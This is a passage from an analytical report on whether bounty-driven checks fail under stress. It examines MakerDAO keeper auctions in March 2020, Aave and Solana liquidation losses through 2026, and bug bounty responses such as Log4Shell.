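Kjäer measured the delay in triggering auctions, from the oracle update that made a loan unsafe to the start of its auction. The median delay was 0.2 minutes on other days and 2.6 minutes on 12 and 13 March. The average rose from 1.7 minutes to 9.3, but the longest delay hardly changed, from 55 minutes to 57.

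Keepers triggered auctions more slowly on the congested network, but bidding mostly failed. Triggering an auction cost only a transaction fee, while bidding also took thousands of Dai per lot. If high fees had driven keepers away, they should have stopped triggering auctions too.

Triggering and bidding are hard to compare directly because they had different deadlines. A trigger that arrived nine minutes late still started the auction, but a counter-bid that late came near the end of the ten-minute window. Some of the failure in bidding could therefore come from the same delays that did little harm to triggering. Kjäer also measures delay from the oracle's price, which was itself hours behind the market.

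The next few days help separate the two causes. On 13 March, members voted to extend the bidding window to six hours, which gave slow bids time to arrive. Yet from 14 to 16 March, only 61.8 percent of auctions covered their debt. Dai was still scarce, and its price hit 1.10 dollars on 16 March, according to MakerDAO's *Episode 78* (2020). In that call, a member of MakerDAO's risk team argued that longer auctions dealt with congestion but did nothing about the shortage of Dai. They may have made the shortage worse, since a bid could now lock up a keeper's money for six hours. Around 17 March, MakerDAO began letting people create Dai against USDC, a token backed by dollars, and every later auction in Kjäer's data covered its debt, including those in early September, when ETH fell by about 30 percent in four days. The timing fits a shortage of Dai, though 102 auctions is a small sample, and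 Kjäer did not investigate why those three days were worse.

Keepers were active on Compound, where they could liquidate a loan in one transaction for a fixed bonus. The Block's *Crypto market drop triggers liquidations across MakerDAO, Compound lending protocols* reports that liquidations there reached a record, with 4.19 million dollars of ETH liquidated in 24 hours. This shows that keepers elsewhere on Ethereum were getting transactions through, although it does not show how many unsafe loans on Compound stayed open.

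Borrowers also coped better than MakerDAO's keepers. According to Kjäer, borrowers rescued 54.3 percent of the debt that was about to become liquidatable on 12 and 13 March, compared with 58.8 percent before the crash. They faced the same fees and shortage of Dai as the keepers, but they had at least an hour to act, and their own collateral was at stake.

### How complete the failure was

Published counts of the auctions differ. MakerDAO counted 4,447 over the whole event, while Kjäer counted 4,094 for ether-backed loans alone on 12 and 13 March. CoinDesk reports 3,994, citing a research group called whiterabbit, and *Optimal Bidding Strategy for Maker Auctions* (2020) gives almost 4,000 for 12 March alone. The gap probably comes partly from other kinds of collateral and partly from different cut-off times. The share of zero bids changes little with the total used. Whiterabbit counted 1,462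 zero bids, which is 37 percent of the lowest total and 33 percent of the highest.

The definition of failure matters more. Suppose a keeper offered the full 5,123 Dai in the first phase and no rival answered. The debt would be covered, but Kjäer would count the auction as a failure because it had no bid in the second phase. About a third of the auctions on those two days ended neither with a zero bid nor in the second phase, and some could be cases like this.

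The size of the loss suggests that these auctions recovered most of what borrowers owed. MakerDAO was left about 5.4 million Dai short, or roughly 3,700 Dai for each of the 1,462 zero bids. That is about the debt on a full lot when ETH trades at 110 dollars, so zero bids alone could account for nearly the whole shortfall, although penalties from successful auctions may have hidden some other losses. On this reading, coverage over the two days was between 30 and 65 percent of auctions, and it may have been higher by value. Kjäer found that keepers liquidated loans with 18.14 million Dai of debt over the two days, and the shortfall is 30 percent of that. *Optimal Bidding Strategy for Maker Auctions* gives a total value of only 10.4 million dollars for 12 March, which would put the loss at about half.

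A range of 30 to 65 percent leaves open whether coverage fell below one half, the threshold for a collapse. Kjäer's hourly prices show that it did in some hours. Between 3 and 4 pm on 12 March, at least three quarters of the auctions that ended sold ETH for almost nothing. The median price was close to zero in four separate hours that day. Bidding worked quite well from 5 to 11 pm, and prices were reasonable, but between 1 and 2 am at least half of the auctions again ended near zero.

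Coverage collapsed, but only for a few hours at a time. MakerDAO says keepers eventually found more Dai and began to outbid the zero bidders, which fits the evening recovery.

### Ordinary congestion or deliberate flooding

Blocknative's *Evidence of Mempool Manipulation on Black Thursday* argues that somebody clogged the network on purpose. Blocknative sells tools for monitoring the mempool, where transactions wait until a miner puts them into a block, and it recorded the mempool's contents during the crash.

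Its analysis explains how a keeper willing to pay any fee could still fail to bid. Each Ethereum account numbers its transactions, and the network processes them in order. When too many transactions are waiting, computers on the network discard those with the lowest fees. If they discard a keeper's transaction number 50, number 51 has to wait until the keeper replaces number 50, whatever fee number 51 offers.

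In auction 1866, a keeper opened with a zero bid at 15:59:50 UTC, at a gas price of 200 gwei, and the network confirmed it 26 seconds later. A rival sent a higher bid at 16:08:01, at a gas price of 450 gwei, nearly two minutes before the auction ended, but an earlier discarded transaction held it up. The rival tried again at 16:15:31 with 4,500 gwei, but by then the auction was over.

The evidence for sabotage comes from earlier in the day. At exactly 09:00 UTC, Blocknative saw a sudden rise in transactions that no miner would accept. More than 20 accounts were sending streams of nearly identical transactions, usually offering about 5 gwei when miners wanted 30 or more. Senders pay only for transactions that enter a block, so filling the mempool this way cost very little. Blocknative once counted 418 versions of the same transaction in under an hour. It concluded that the liquidations were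 "an engineered event". ForkLog's *Hackers Took Advantage of ETH Mempool Congestion to Steal $8.3M MakerDAO* adds that the culprits appeared to have run a test on 8 March.

There are good reasons to be less certain. The flooding that Blocknative describes came mostly in the morning, hours before auction 1866, and Blocknative does not connect the accounts responsible to the two zero bidders. It also notes that the pattern might come from backrunning, in which trading bots compete to place an order directly after somebody else's. It calls its findings "in-process" and sells the kind of monitoring it recommends. MakerDAO wrote in April that there was not enough evidence to confirm or rule out an attack, but this was before Blocknative published its findings.

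Ordinary congestion seems sufficient to explain the stuck bids. A crash in ETH fills the network on its own, and Kjäer points out that MakerDAO's own keeper program had no proper strategy for setting gas prices until its developers added one on 13 March. Flooding may well have made the congestion worse, but it does not explain why a keeper ran out of Dai. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) likewise treats the day as a set of interacting failures in the market, the network, the auctions and the keepers' participation.

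If the flooding was deliberate, though, the implications for bounty-driven checks are worse. Keepers would then have been absent at the same time partly because one of them had blocked the others. Adding more keepers would give little protection against a rival who could block them all with a few cheap transactions.

### Profiting from other keepers' absence

The two keepers who bid zero took part because they expected to make money, as the participation condition predicts. But they protected nobody, because the auction relied on competition to make profit-seeking keepers bid a fair price. A keeper bidding alone has no reason to offer 5,123 Dai for a lot it can buy for one wei. The number of keepers present is therefore a poor measure of coverage in an auction, because the lender's protection comes mostly from the second bidder.

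A higher reward should attract that second bidder. Glassnode reports that several copycats did notice the strange auctions and join in, but they also bid zero. One participant in MakerDAO's call thought honest keepers had little reason to compete. The leading zero bidder held around 100,000 ETH by then, according to another participant, and could outbid them. A keeper who made a losing bid would have raised the price, which would have helped the borrower and the protocol, but the keeper would have earned nothing and still paid for gas.

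Newcomers also needed time to set up. A member of Grapefruit Trading, a trading firm, said on the call that it was not running a keeper because the instructions were not much help, and offered to start work on the instructions that day. This seriously weakens the argument that crises bring in checkers by raising rewards, because a firm that needs days to set up a bot cannot respond to a reward that lasts for hours, however large.

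Few spare keepers had built up during the quiet months before the crash. Kjäer found that, outside the two days of the crash, the median auction sold ETH for 97.4 percent of its market price. That was good for borrowers, but it left keepers with less than 3 percent to cover fees, capital and running costs. Kjäer suggests that thin returns may discourage people from setting up a keeper, which leaves less money available when many loans fail at once.

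The ETH won with bids of zero was worth about 8.32 million dollars. The protocol bore most of this loss, as the 5.4 million Dai shortfall. Borrowers received up to 2.5 million dollars less than they would have if the auctions had worked, according to The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020). Holders of MKR, MakerDAO's voting token, decided not to compensate them.

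MKR holders bore the shortfall because the protocol created and sold new tokens to cover it, which reduced each existing token's share of the total. The auctions began on 19 March, and by 29 March buyers had paid 5.3 million Dai for 20,980 MKR, about 253 Dai each. This time there were bidders, including some who were not mainly seeking a profit. A group of Dai users called the backstop syndicate had promised to offer 100 Dai per token to make sure the tokens sold. Again, nobody had a duty to bid, but buyers had a week to prepare, and some still needed help. The Block's *The Maker Foundation appears to be winning MKR auctions* (2020) reported that the Foundation seemed to have won all of the first 33 auctions, and that the Foundation said it was giving some bidders technical assistance.

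## Liquidation records from 2021 to 2026: did keepers fail again?

Keepers did not fail again on the scale of March 2020, at least in the crashes for which bad-debt figures exist. In March 2020, MakerDAO's shortfall was about 30 percent of the debt that keepers liquidated. Aave's was about 0.3 percent in October 2025, and lower in the other market-wide crashes with a known figure. Some individual large loans went much worse, and in two episodes keepers did harm by being too eager.

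### Bad debt in six crashes and two large loans

Most of the figures concern Aave, and few come from sources independent of it. Aave Labs' *How Aave Liquidations Perform Under Volatile Conditions* gives totals for May 2021 and early 2026. Chiu and Danisman use Ethereum records to cover August 2024, February 2025 and a loss in November 2022, when a trader used Aave to bet $63 million against CRV, the token of the exchange Curve. The Block's *Solend accrues $6 million in bad debt from a single underwater loan* describes another large loan that went bad in November 2022, on the Solana blockchain.

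Much of the rest comes from Chaos Labs, a risk firm that ran part of Aave's pricing system. CoinDesk (2025) relied on the firm when it reported that Aave came through February 2025 without trouble and that its existing bad debt shrank. Chaos Labs (2025) and Chaos Labs (2026) are the firm's own reports on the next two crashes. The June 2026 figure comes from *Collateral Liquidation* (2026), an article based on data from the analytics firm Datum Labs.

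| Event | Where | Liquidated | Bad debt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021, one week | Aave V2 | $362 million | No figure | – |
| November 2022 | Aave V2, one loan of CRV | $63 million | $1.3 million | 2.1% |
| November 2022 | Solend, one loan backed by SOL | $40 million | $6 million | 15% |
| August 2024 | Aave V3 on Ethereum | $258 million | Under $0.3 million | Under 0.12% |
| February 2025 | Aave V3 on Ethereum | $190 million | No new bad debt reported | 0% |
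| 10 October 2025 | Aave, all networks | $180 million | $0.5 million | 0.3% |
| Week to 2 February 2026 | Aave, all networks | $202 million | $0.03 million | 0.015% |
| 31 January to 5 February 2026 | Aave, all networks | $429 million | No figure | – |
| June 2026, one week | Aave V3 on Ethereum | $168 million | No figure | – |

For the two single loans, the ratio uses the loan's size. The August 2024 entry is uncertain because of rounding. Chiu and Danisman say Aave had zero bad loans in 2024, but their table gives 0.00 percent of about $6 billion. Rounding to two decimals could hide up to $300,000 in bad loans, ten times the loss that Chaos Labs reported for the week to 2 February 2026.

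The October total is in dispute. Aave Labs puts it at more than $250 million, which would lower the ratio to 0.2 percent. *Collateral Liquidation* reports $145 million for that week on Ethereum, and by Aave Labs' count Ethereum accounts for three quarters of the value Aave has ever liquidated. At that share, the total would be about $193 million, so Chaos Labs' figure is probably more accurate.

The most regrettable gap is for June 2026, because *Collateral Liquidation* does not report bad debt for that month, when keepers had more to do relative to Aave's size than in either earlier crash. Aave's loans on Ethereum had shrunk from $25.6 billion the previous September to $7.5 billion, and that week's liquidations came to 2.23 percent of them, compared with 0.65 percent in October. Headlines about such days cannot fill the gap. Bloomberg's *Crypto Liquidations Top $1 Billion as Bitcoin's Slide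 Deepens* (2026) reports almost $1.5 billion in 24 hours at the start of June, but that figure measures exchanges closing their customers' trades, which is mostly separate from keepers closing loans.

Several of these firms have an interest in reporting good results. Aave Labs develops the protocol. LlamaRisk, another risk firm, works for Aave under a contract renewed in May 2026, and its *Monthly Community Update* (2026) says that part of its pay is now in Aave's own token. Chaos Labs states that no third party paid for its 2026 analysis, but it was reporting on a system it helped to run. Anyone can recount the liquidations on the blockchain, so these firms could not easily invent a total, but they do choose what to count and which losses to call minimal. A second Chaos Labs report in February 2026 covers $467 million of collateral seized over seven days and calls the bad debt minimal without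 giving a figure.

Bad debt also understates how many loans keepers missed. At the 83 percent threshold that Chaos Labs gives for ETH, a missed loan becomes bad debt only if ETH falls another 17 percent. In October 2025, ETH fell about 20 percent and prices soon rebounded. If no keeper had acted, only the ETH-backed loans that became unsafe in the first 4 percent of the fall would have become bad debt. Low bad debt that day is therefore weak evidence that keepers were quick.

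The sell-off of early 2026 is a better test, because ETH fell by 30 to 40 percent over a week. After a 35 percent fall, any loan that had become unsafe by the time ETH was down 22 percent would have turned into bad debt if no keeper had liquidated it. The low losses that week make it unlikely that keepers stayed away for days. They could still have stopped for an hour or two, as long as the failures at MakerDAO lasted, and weekly totals would not show it.

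### What went wrong in October 2025

On 10 October 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs on Chinese goods, Bitcoin fell 12 percent in half an hour and some smaller tokens lost more than half their value in ten minutes. *Signals and Spoils* (2026) calls it the largest day of liquidations in crypto history. Keepers were active that day. The paper counts 53 of them liquidating Aave loans on Base and 807 liquidation transactions on Optimism, both cheaper networks that run alongside Ethereum. By comparison, MakerDAO had about four active keepers in March 2020.

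Chaos Labs' figure of about $500,000 includes roughly $400,000 of recorded losses and another $98,000 that the firm expected to follow. Most of the recorded losses came from loans of CRV and ENS, two tokens that trade thinly on the blockchain. A keeper who liquidates such a loan has to buy the borrowed token to repay it, and in a thin market that purchase drives up the price. CRV had caused the November 2022 loss in a similar way, after its price rebounded.

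Somebody also exploited out-of-date oracle prices. Suppose a user deposits $100 of ETH and borrows tokens that the oracle values at $80 but that sell for $110. The user can sell the tokens, abandon the ETH and come out $10 ahead. From the start, repaying the whole loan would cost a keeper $110 and recover only $100 of ETH, so a faster keeper would not have helped.

The oracle lag came from Smart Value Recapture, a scheme run by Chainlink, which supplies Aave's prices. Under the scheme, keepers bid for the right to act first on a new price. On 10 October this held back some updates by five blocks, about a minute. In that time, market prices moved away from the delayed prices by 32 percent for LINK, Chainlink's own token, and 45 percent for AAVE.

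When the update arrived, the oracle price dropped in one step, as MakerDAO's had done after an hour's delay. For example, a loan of $71.40 against $100 of LINK, with a liquidation threshold of 75 percent, has a health factor of 1.05, so keepers cannot liquidate it. After a single 32 percent drop, the collateral is worth $68, less than the debt, and the loan has gone from safe to insolvent without ever being profitable to liquidate. Prices recovered soon afterwards, and Chaos Labs concludes that the delay caused no further losses but could have caused some in a longer fall.

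The third problem was a loan of about $88,000 in ENS with $2 of collateral left. A keeper who repaid it would have received at most $2, so nobody did. This is the plainest example of the participation condition, although by then a keeper could have saved almost nothing. No liquidation had taken place, so Chaos Labs left the loan out of its total for recorded losses, which therefore omitted a fifth of the damage.

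### Small loans nobody wanted and one loan too large to sell

In the sell-off of early 2026, the loans that keepers handled badly were among the largest and smallest. A user of Aave's forum argues in *Aave v3* that on 31 January, with gas above 400 gwei, keepers passed over hundreds of loans with health factors between 0.95 and 1, some for days. The post is a weak source because it describes these loans as "just above" the liquidation threshold when they were below it, and elsewhere defines them as solvent loans with health factors above 1.

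The forum user's band of neglected loans roughly matches the participation condition. At 400 gwei, with ETH at $2,300, a liquidation using 400,000 units of gas costs $368. With a 5 percent bonus, a keeper has to repay at least $7,360 of debt to break even. According to Chiu and Danisman, Aave lets keepers repay only half of a loan while its health factor is above 0.95, so the loan itself has to be at least $14,720. Below 0.95, a keeper may repay the whole loan.

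If this is right, the share of unsafe loans that keepers closed did fall under stress, as the decline claim says. The post describes these loans as numerous but low in value. Chaos Labs traced that week's only notable loss, about $30,000, to keepers' liquidation of a large holder of the token BAL. The sale helped push BAL's price down 60 percent in two hours, which caused another BAL-backed loan to go bad.

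At the other end, one borrower had pledged about 2 percent of all AAVE tokens. Keepers would usually repay half of such a loan at once, but too few people were buying AAVE for a keeper to resell that much, so keepers liquidated the loan in smaller parts. Chaos Labs lists nine liquidations over about two hours, which seized $8.6 million of collateral in total. Nearly two hours later, the trading firm Wintermute seized another $10.8 million in a single transaction and seems to have sold the tokens privately.

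The health factor recovered after most of the slices, so the loan was unsafe for only part of the four hours, and Aave lost nothing. Still, more than half of the collateral went to one firm, Wintermute, which was willing to hold a falling token. Chaos Labs calls this atypical, because most keepers avoid holding collateral in a stressed market. If Wintermute had declined, the other keepers might have kept liquidating in slices, or the price might have fallen faster than they could sell.

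### Too many keepers on Solana

In January 2022, keepers on Solana caused trouble by sending too many transactions. Prices had crashed, many loans were open to liquidation, and a failed transaction cost almost nothing, so every bot owner had an incentive to send many copies of the same transaction. Suppose a liquidation pays $1,000 and each failed attempt costs a tenth of a cent. Sending 10,000 copies costs $10, which is worth it if the copies raise the chance of winning by more than one percentage point.

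In a blog post quoted in AMBCrypto's *Here's what led to a week of turmoil on Solana's network*, the lending protocol Solend estimated that attempts to liquidate its loans made up about two thirds of all transactions during the worst of the spamming. The duplicate transactions crowded out borrowers trying to repay, and keepers then liquidated some of those borrowers. Helius' *A Complete History of Solana Outages* dates the congestion to 6–12 January, with more on 21–23 January, and reports that the share of successful transactions fell by as much as 70 percent.

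Costs on Solana stayed so low that keepers had no reason to hold back, the reverse of what the critics expect. Solana had no fee for priority at the time, so bots competed by sending more transactions, and the congestion affected other users. On Ethereum, keepers bid on gas, which at least puts the most urgent transactions first.

Even a small charge for failed attempts can stop bots from flooding a network. In the spring of 2022, bots flooded Solana to buy newly issued digital collectibles, and the developers of the sale program began charging 0.01 SOL for certain invalid attempts. According to Helius, bot owners lost more than 426 SOL within days and the spam stopped. Solana's developers later limited the traffic from any one sender and let users pay for priority.

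Those changes came too late for Solend's largest loan. In November 2022, SOL halved in three days, and the borrower owed $29.7 million against $32.6 million of collateral, as The Block's *Solend struggling to liquidate SOL loan due to congestion* reported. The loan was well past its limit, but price updates were arriving only intermittently on a congested network. If SOL fell another 9 percent, the collateral would no longer cover the debt. By the next day, the borrower owed $8 million against $2 million of collateral, and Solend's treasury had to cover the difference.

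Solend's founder said that congestion and very different prices across exchanges had caused oracle problems that slowed the liquidation. The founder had an obvious interest in blaming the network. But keepers did repay most of the original $40 million in small pieces, which is more consistent with keepers being obstructed than with them giving up.

### Keepers who liquidated sound loans

On 10 March 2026, keepers liquidated 34 Aave accounts that should have been safe. The collateral was wstETH, a token that represents ETH earning interest, so its exchange rate against ordinary staked ETH rises slowly. Aave caps the rate to stop anyone from inflating it. The cap is a past rate plus an allowance for growth since then.

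An automated system run by Chaos Labs tried to update both the past rate and its date. The rate should have risen from 1.1572 to 1.2282, but the contract allowed a rise of only 3 percent every three days, so it stopped at 1.1919. The date updated in full. The contract then added a week's growth to the low rate and set a cap of about 1.1939, some 2.85 percent below the true value.

Any loan in the affected category with a health factor under 1.0288 became open to liquidation. Keepers seized 10,938 wstETH, worth about $26 million. Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* puts their gains, including a small protocol fee, at roughly 499 ETH. Of this, 116 ETH was the ordinary liquidation bonus, and the other 382 ETH came from buying the collateral at the wrong price. Aave recovered some of the money and planned to compensate the borrowers from its treasury.

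The contract recorded no bad debt, so by its own measure coverage here was excellent. But a keeper's reward depends on the health factor the contract computes, and keepers earn at least as much when that figure is wrong as when it is right. A keeper who noticed the error and held back would have left the profit to a rival. A high volume of liquidations therefore cannot by itself show that keepers protected anyone.

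LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* argues that Chaos Labs could have caught the error by simulating the update, the first the system had ever pushed, because the limit on rate changes was fixed and public. The criticism seems right, though LlamaRisk was also asking for a formal role in approving such updates. LlamaRisk says it noticed the odd liquidations within minutes but had no power to stop them, so paid monitoring protected these borrowers no better than keepers, who had no duty to protect them.

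### When nobody will buy at a workable price

On the same October day that cost Aave $500,000, the exchange Hyperliquid ran out of ordinary ways to liquidate some customers' positions. Hyperliquid offers perpetual futures, contracts that let people bet on a price with mostly borrowed exposure. In *Autodeleveraging*, Chitra (2026) describes a trader who puts up $1,000 to hold a $10,000 position. The exchange may liquidate the position after the price falls 9 percent, and the trader's money is gone after it falls 10 percent. If the price falls 12 percent before the exchange can sell, the account is $200 short.

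When there are many such accounts and the insurance fund can't cover them, the exchange turns to auto-deleveraging, which forces traders on the winning side to close their positions against the losers' at a price that keeps the exchange solvent. Most exchanges start with the traders whose percentage profit multiplied by leverage is highest. Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (Campbell, Hey and colleagues, 2026) explains that this step becomes necessary when there are no willing buyers, or when the available bids would leave the exchange insolvent.

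This event comes closer than any other after March 2020 to the collapse critics describe. Voluntary buyers did not take on $2.1 billion of positions at workable prices, so Hyperliquid had to force its own customers to absorb them. But it is an imperfect example of a failing bounty-driven check, because a small group controls much of how Hyperliquid stays solvent, whereas anyone may liquidate a loan on Aave.

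Centralised exchanges usually carry out liquidations themselves and have a strong incentive to do it well. Yet Chitra reports that several venues resorted to auto-deleveraging that day after exhausting their insurance funds, and his analysis suggests that Binance, the largest, overused it far more than Hyperliquid did. In-house liquidation therefore failed in the same crash that Aave's keepers mostly handled. This is only weak evidence against the claim that keepers are less reliable than in-house teams under stress, because the in-house teams had a harder job. A position with ten times leverage starts with a 10 percent cushion, while an Aave borrower who uses ETH as collateral still has 17 percent left when liquidation begins.

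How much the winners lost is uncertain. Chitra, who works at the crypto risk firm Gauntlet, estimates that Hyperliquid took $45.0 million to $51.7 million more from them than it needed to. Campbell and colleagues object that Chitra models a levy on profits, while exchanges close positions. If the closing price is fair, nobody loses wealth at that moment. They also cite an analysis of Hyperliquid's records, which found that many of the closed bets on falling prices ended near the bottom of the market, a good time to get out.

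### Could keepers have helped after the KelpDAO exploit?

The potential loss from the KelpDAO exploit of April 2026 is many times larger than all the bad debt in the table. It is missing from the table because keepers could have done almost nothing about it. KelpDAO issues rsETH, another token that represents staked ETH. On 18 April, an attacker forged a message to the system that moves rsETH between blockchains and received 116,500 unbacked tokens. The attacker then deposited 89,567 of them on Aave and borrowed about $193 million, nearly all of it in WETH, which is ETH in token form.

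Aave service providers' *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) gives the health factors of these loans as 1.01 to 1.03. Keepers could not liquidate them because the oracle still valued the tokens at their old price. Correcting the price promptly would not have prevented bad debt. In the milder of the report's two scenarios, rsETH loses 15 percent, and the collateral for the attacker's largest loan, of $121.3 million, would have been worth about $111.3 million. Keepers could have seized all of it and still left about $10 million unpaid. The report puts Aave's possible bad debt at $123.7 million in that scenario and $230.1 million in the other.

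People with emergency powers were also slow. They began to freeze rsETH on Aave at about 19:00, almost an hour and a half after the exploit. The Defiant, a crypto news site, blames Aave's earlier decision to accept rsETH on generous terms and in very large amounts. That decision came from the salaried side of Aave's safety system.

The exploit did weaken keepers in another way. Frightened depositors withdrew WETH until the pool was empty. A keeper who liquidated a loan backed by WETH would then have received a claim on the pool that could not be exchanged for WETH until borrowers repaid, so the keeper could not have sold the collateral straight away. Glassnode's *Anatomy of a Liquidity Freeze* estimates that the pool was empty about seven hours before Aave's protective freeze on WETH. It dates the freeze to 19 April, while the incident report dates it to 20 April. If ETH had fallen sharply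 that week, keepers would have had to wait for their money, a risk the incident report warns of.

Aave had to trigger the liquidation of the attacker's remaining loans itself. The Block's *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions* (2026) reports that Aave's token holders voted to lower the oracle price of rsETH temporarily so that the loans would become unsafe. The liquidation followed on 6 May, and the collateral went to a recovery fund.

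### Why the later records look better

Unlike MakerDAO's keepers in 2020, keepers on Aave don't have to lock up money in an auction. A flash loan, which lasts for a single transaction, also protects them from being left with a falling token. If selling the collateral brings in too little to repay the loan, the network cancels every step and the keeper loses only the transaction fee.

But a keeper who uses a flash loan still needs an immediate buyer. With the AAVE-backed loan in February 2026, keepers could take no more than the market would absorb at that moment, and the empty WETH pools of April would have stopped them completely. Flash loans solve a shortage of keepers' capital but not a shortage of buyers, which caused much of the bad debt in October 2025. The liquidation totals also don't separate out liquidations that used flash loans, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement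 came from them.

There are also more keepers than in 2020, and they bid against each other for priority in liquidations. In the second Chaos Labs report of February 2026, Aave's share of these bids was $3.11 million. Aave gets 65 percent of each bid, so keepers must have bid about $4.8 million in total, on liquidations that paid $13.9 million in bonuses. They gave up about a third of their reward during a crash, which they would do only if they expected the rest to cover slippage and fees. For loans of ordinary size in widely traded tokens, this is good evidence against the premise that stress makes liquidation unprofitable.

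Network capacity has improved less than one might expect. If the forum user's figure is right, gas prices on Ethereum went as high in January 2026 as in March 2020. The main change is that many small loans are now on cheaper networks. Aave Labs reports that 80 percent of liquidations by number take place outside Ethereum, and that these typically average $4,000 to $7,000, compared with more than $50,000 on Ethereum. Many of those smaller loans would not be worth a keeper's transaction fee on Ethereum when gas prices are high.

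The cheaper networks also have problems. LlamaRisk's *Monthly Community Update* (2026) for February describes persistent bad debt on the Polygon network from a euro token that hardly trades. LlamaRisk also backed a larger bonus for keepers there on loans secured by a form of Bitcoin, because they had to pay to move money between networks.

Claims about keepers' speed deserve more caution. *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* states that bots now liquidate over 70 percent of eligible loans instantly. It cites Perez and colleagues, whose data come from Compound and end in September 2020, so the figure cannot show how keepers behaved in any of the crashes in the table.

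### How much depends on five bots

*Collateral Liquidation* reports that 575 addresses competed to liquidate loans on three Ethereum lending protocols from the start of 2025, and that the five most active took about 87 percent of the profit. One owner can use several addresses, so there were probably fewer than 575 independent keepers.

The article's profit total of $207.6 million looks too high. It is about 10 percent of the roughly $2 billion of collateral that the article reports keepers cleared. Chaos Labs' reports put the bonuses on Aave at between 4.6 and 5.6 percent of the value liquidated, before keepers' costs. Datum Labs may have counted something besides profit, or the two totals may cover different periods. The 87 percent share could still be about right if the error affects all addresses alike, but it needs a second source.

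*A Multi-Venue Solana/DeFi Microstructure Data Corpus* (2026) offers a partial check. The top five keepers made 46 percent of the 18,750 Aave liquidations it records. The concentration index is 0.071, the value that 14 equal-sized keepers would produce. The record covers 2023, 2024 and part of 2026, but not 2025, and it counts liquidations instead of profit. Both figures can be correct if the leading keepers liquidate most of the large loans and leave the small ones to others.

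Aave may not depend on these five, even though they earn a large share of the profit. In a race for a fixed bonus, a bot that loses by a fraction of a second earns nothing, yet it could have closed the loan a moment later. Losing the leading five might therefore delay the closing of ordinary loans by only seconds.

Large loans are more worrying, because few keepers have the money or the trading contacts to take them on when the market is thin. The leading bots may also depend on the same supplier of blockchain data or the same places to sell collateral, and a shock to one of those could stop several bots at once. The records contain no test of this. *Collateral Liquidation* observes that the leading bots "have so far always chosen to show up".

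## Bug bounty data: hunters keep coming, and the people who receive reports give way

In the two periods of stress with good public figures, December 2021 and 2026, bug hunters sent more reports than recipients could handle, which is the opposite of what the critics predict. One software project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, and by April it was getting them about twice as fast as the year before.

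### How hunters respond to pay and competition

Studies of ordinary times suggest that most hunters respond only weakly to money. In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) analysed HackerOne's records from August 2014 to January 2020, which included over 3,800 monthly observations of programmes and more than 50,000 valid reports. They estimated how the number of valid reports a programme receives each month depends on its average bounty, age, industry and speed in resolving reports, among other factors. A 10 percent higher bounty brought only 1 to 2 percent more valid reports, an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2.

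By the same formula, halving the bounty would reduce a programme's reports by 7 to 13 percent. A crisis that doubled the work behind each report would halve a hunter's pay per hour, so it might reduce reports by about the same amount, which is far from a collapse. This inference is rough because the data come from ordinary months and the formula breaks down near zero, where it predicts no reports if there is no bounty.

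Sridhar and Ng think their estimate is probably too low, because they had no measure of how serious each flaw was. Ng also worked at HackerOne, which benefits if clients believe that small bounties are enough.

Google's experience supports the low figure for the average flaw but not for the most valuable ones. In July 2024 the company raised its top reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang and colleagues compared the periods before and after the change and found an elasticity of about 0.2 across all flaws in the programme, but 7.2 for flaws in the most sensitive systems. Hunters found about six of these in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after it. With so few cases, the true elasticity could be anywhere from 2 to 32.

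The number of newcomers barely changed, but a few of them were very productive. Established hunters shifted towards the flaws that paid more. A company that raises rewards in an emergency may therefore get few extra reports overall, but more of the ones it most needs. It may also have to wait, because hunters often take weeks or months to find a new flaw.

Hunters have limited time, which matters if many companies need them in the same week. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Discoveries peaked soon after a programme launched, then fell roughly in proportion to time to the power of −0.4, so its sixteenth week would yield about a third as many as its first. Hunters had good reason to move on, because the chance of finding another flaw in the same programme fell faster than the reward for it rose.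 For each new programme launched in a given month, each existing programme received 1.2 to 2.3 fewer reports.

Sridhar and Ng doubt that result because companies may start programmes when they see existing ones receiving many reports, which would distort the comparison. To get around this, they predicted the number of launches from publicly reported data breaches, which push companies towards starting a programme. The effect was then about 0.07 fewer reports per launch, give or take 0.16, so it could well be zero. But at the pessimistic end of that range, a programme would lose more than four reports if 20 others launched in one month, and the median programme gets only four a month.

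### Log4Shell in December 2021

None of these studies covers an emergency. On 9 December 2021, the Apache Software Foundation disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a free logging component used in a huge number of web applications. The flaw, called Log4Shell, was easy to exploit and let attackers take full control of a server. Companies worldwide needed to check their systems at once.

Hunters began reporting Log4Shell immediately. HackerOne (2021) counted hundreds of reports within 24 hours, and nearly 1,200 from 417 hunters by 15 December. According to PortSwigger's *Leading platforms report back from the front line*, nearly 30 percent of the hunters who submitted anything to HackerOne on the peak day reported Log4Shell. The European platform YesWeHack received 140 Log4Shell reports in the first week.

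Money explains part of this. Coinbase offered a $30,000 bonus, and the hotel company Hyatt offered $25,000 for a successful attack on its systems. But HackerOne's *Log4Shell* (2022) lists $607,000 in rewards, of which only $78,000 was bonuses, and nearly 100 of the early reports went to programmes that pay nothing.

The companies receiving the reports were slower. A week after the disclosure, HackerOne's customers had received 1,350 reports and had confirmed and paid for 75, under 6 percent. Many of the others were still in triage. Some customers asked for 30 days before processing any, while attackers were already using the flaw. Several months later, Computer Weekly's *Log4Shell How friendly hackers rose to the challenge* put the number of rewarded reports at 398, with rewards totaling $1.28 million. HackerOne had received over 2,000 reports by early 2022, so at least four in five earned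 nothing. Many of these were probably duplicates, since several hunters could find the same vulnerable server.

Log4Shell is a fairly easy test for hunters, though, because it raised the need for checks without making the work harder. A hunter could copy a published test and try it on one server after another, whereas MakerDAO's keepers in March 2020 had to find scarce Dai and get transactions through a congested network. Log4Shell didn't put hunters under correlated stress, but it came closer to doing so for reviewers, because security staff were already working around the clock to find Log4j in their own systems when the reports came in.

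### curl before and after the reward

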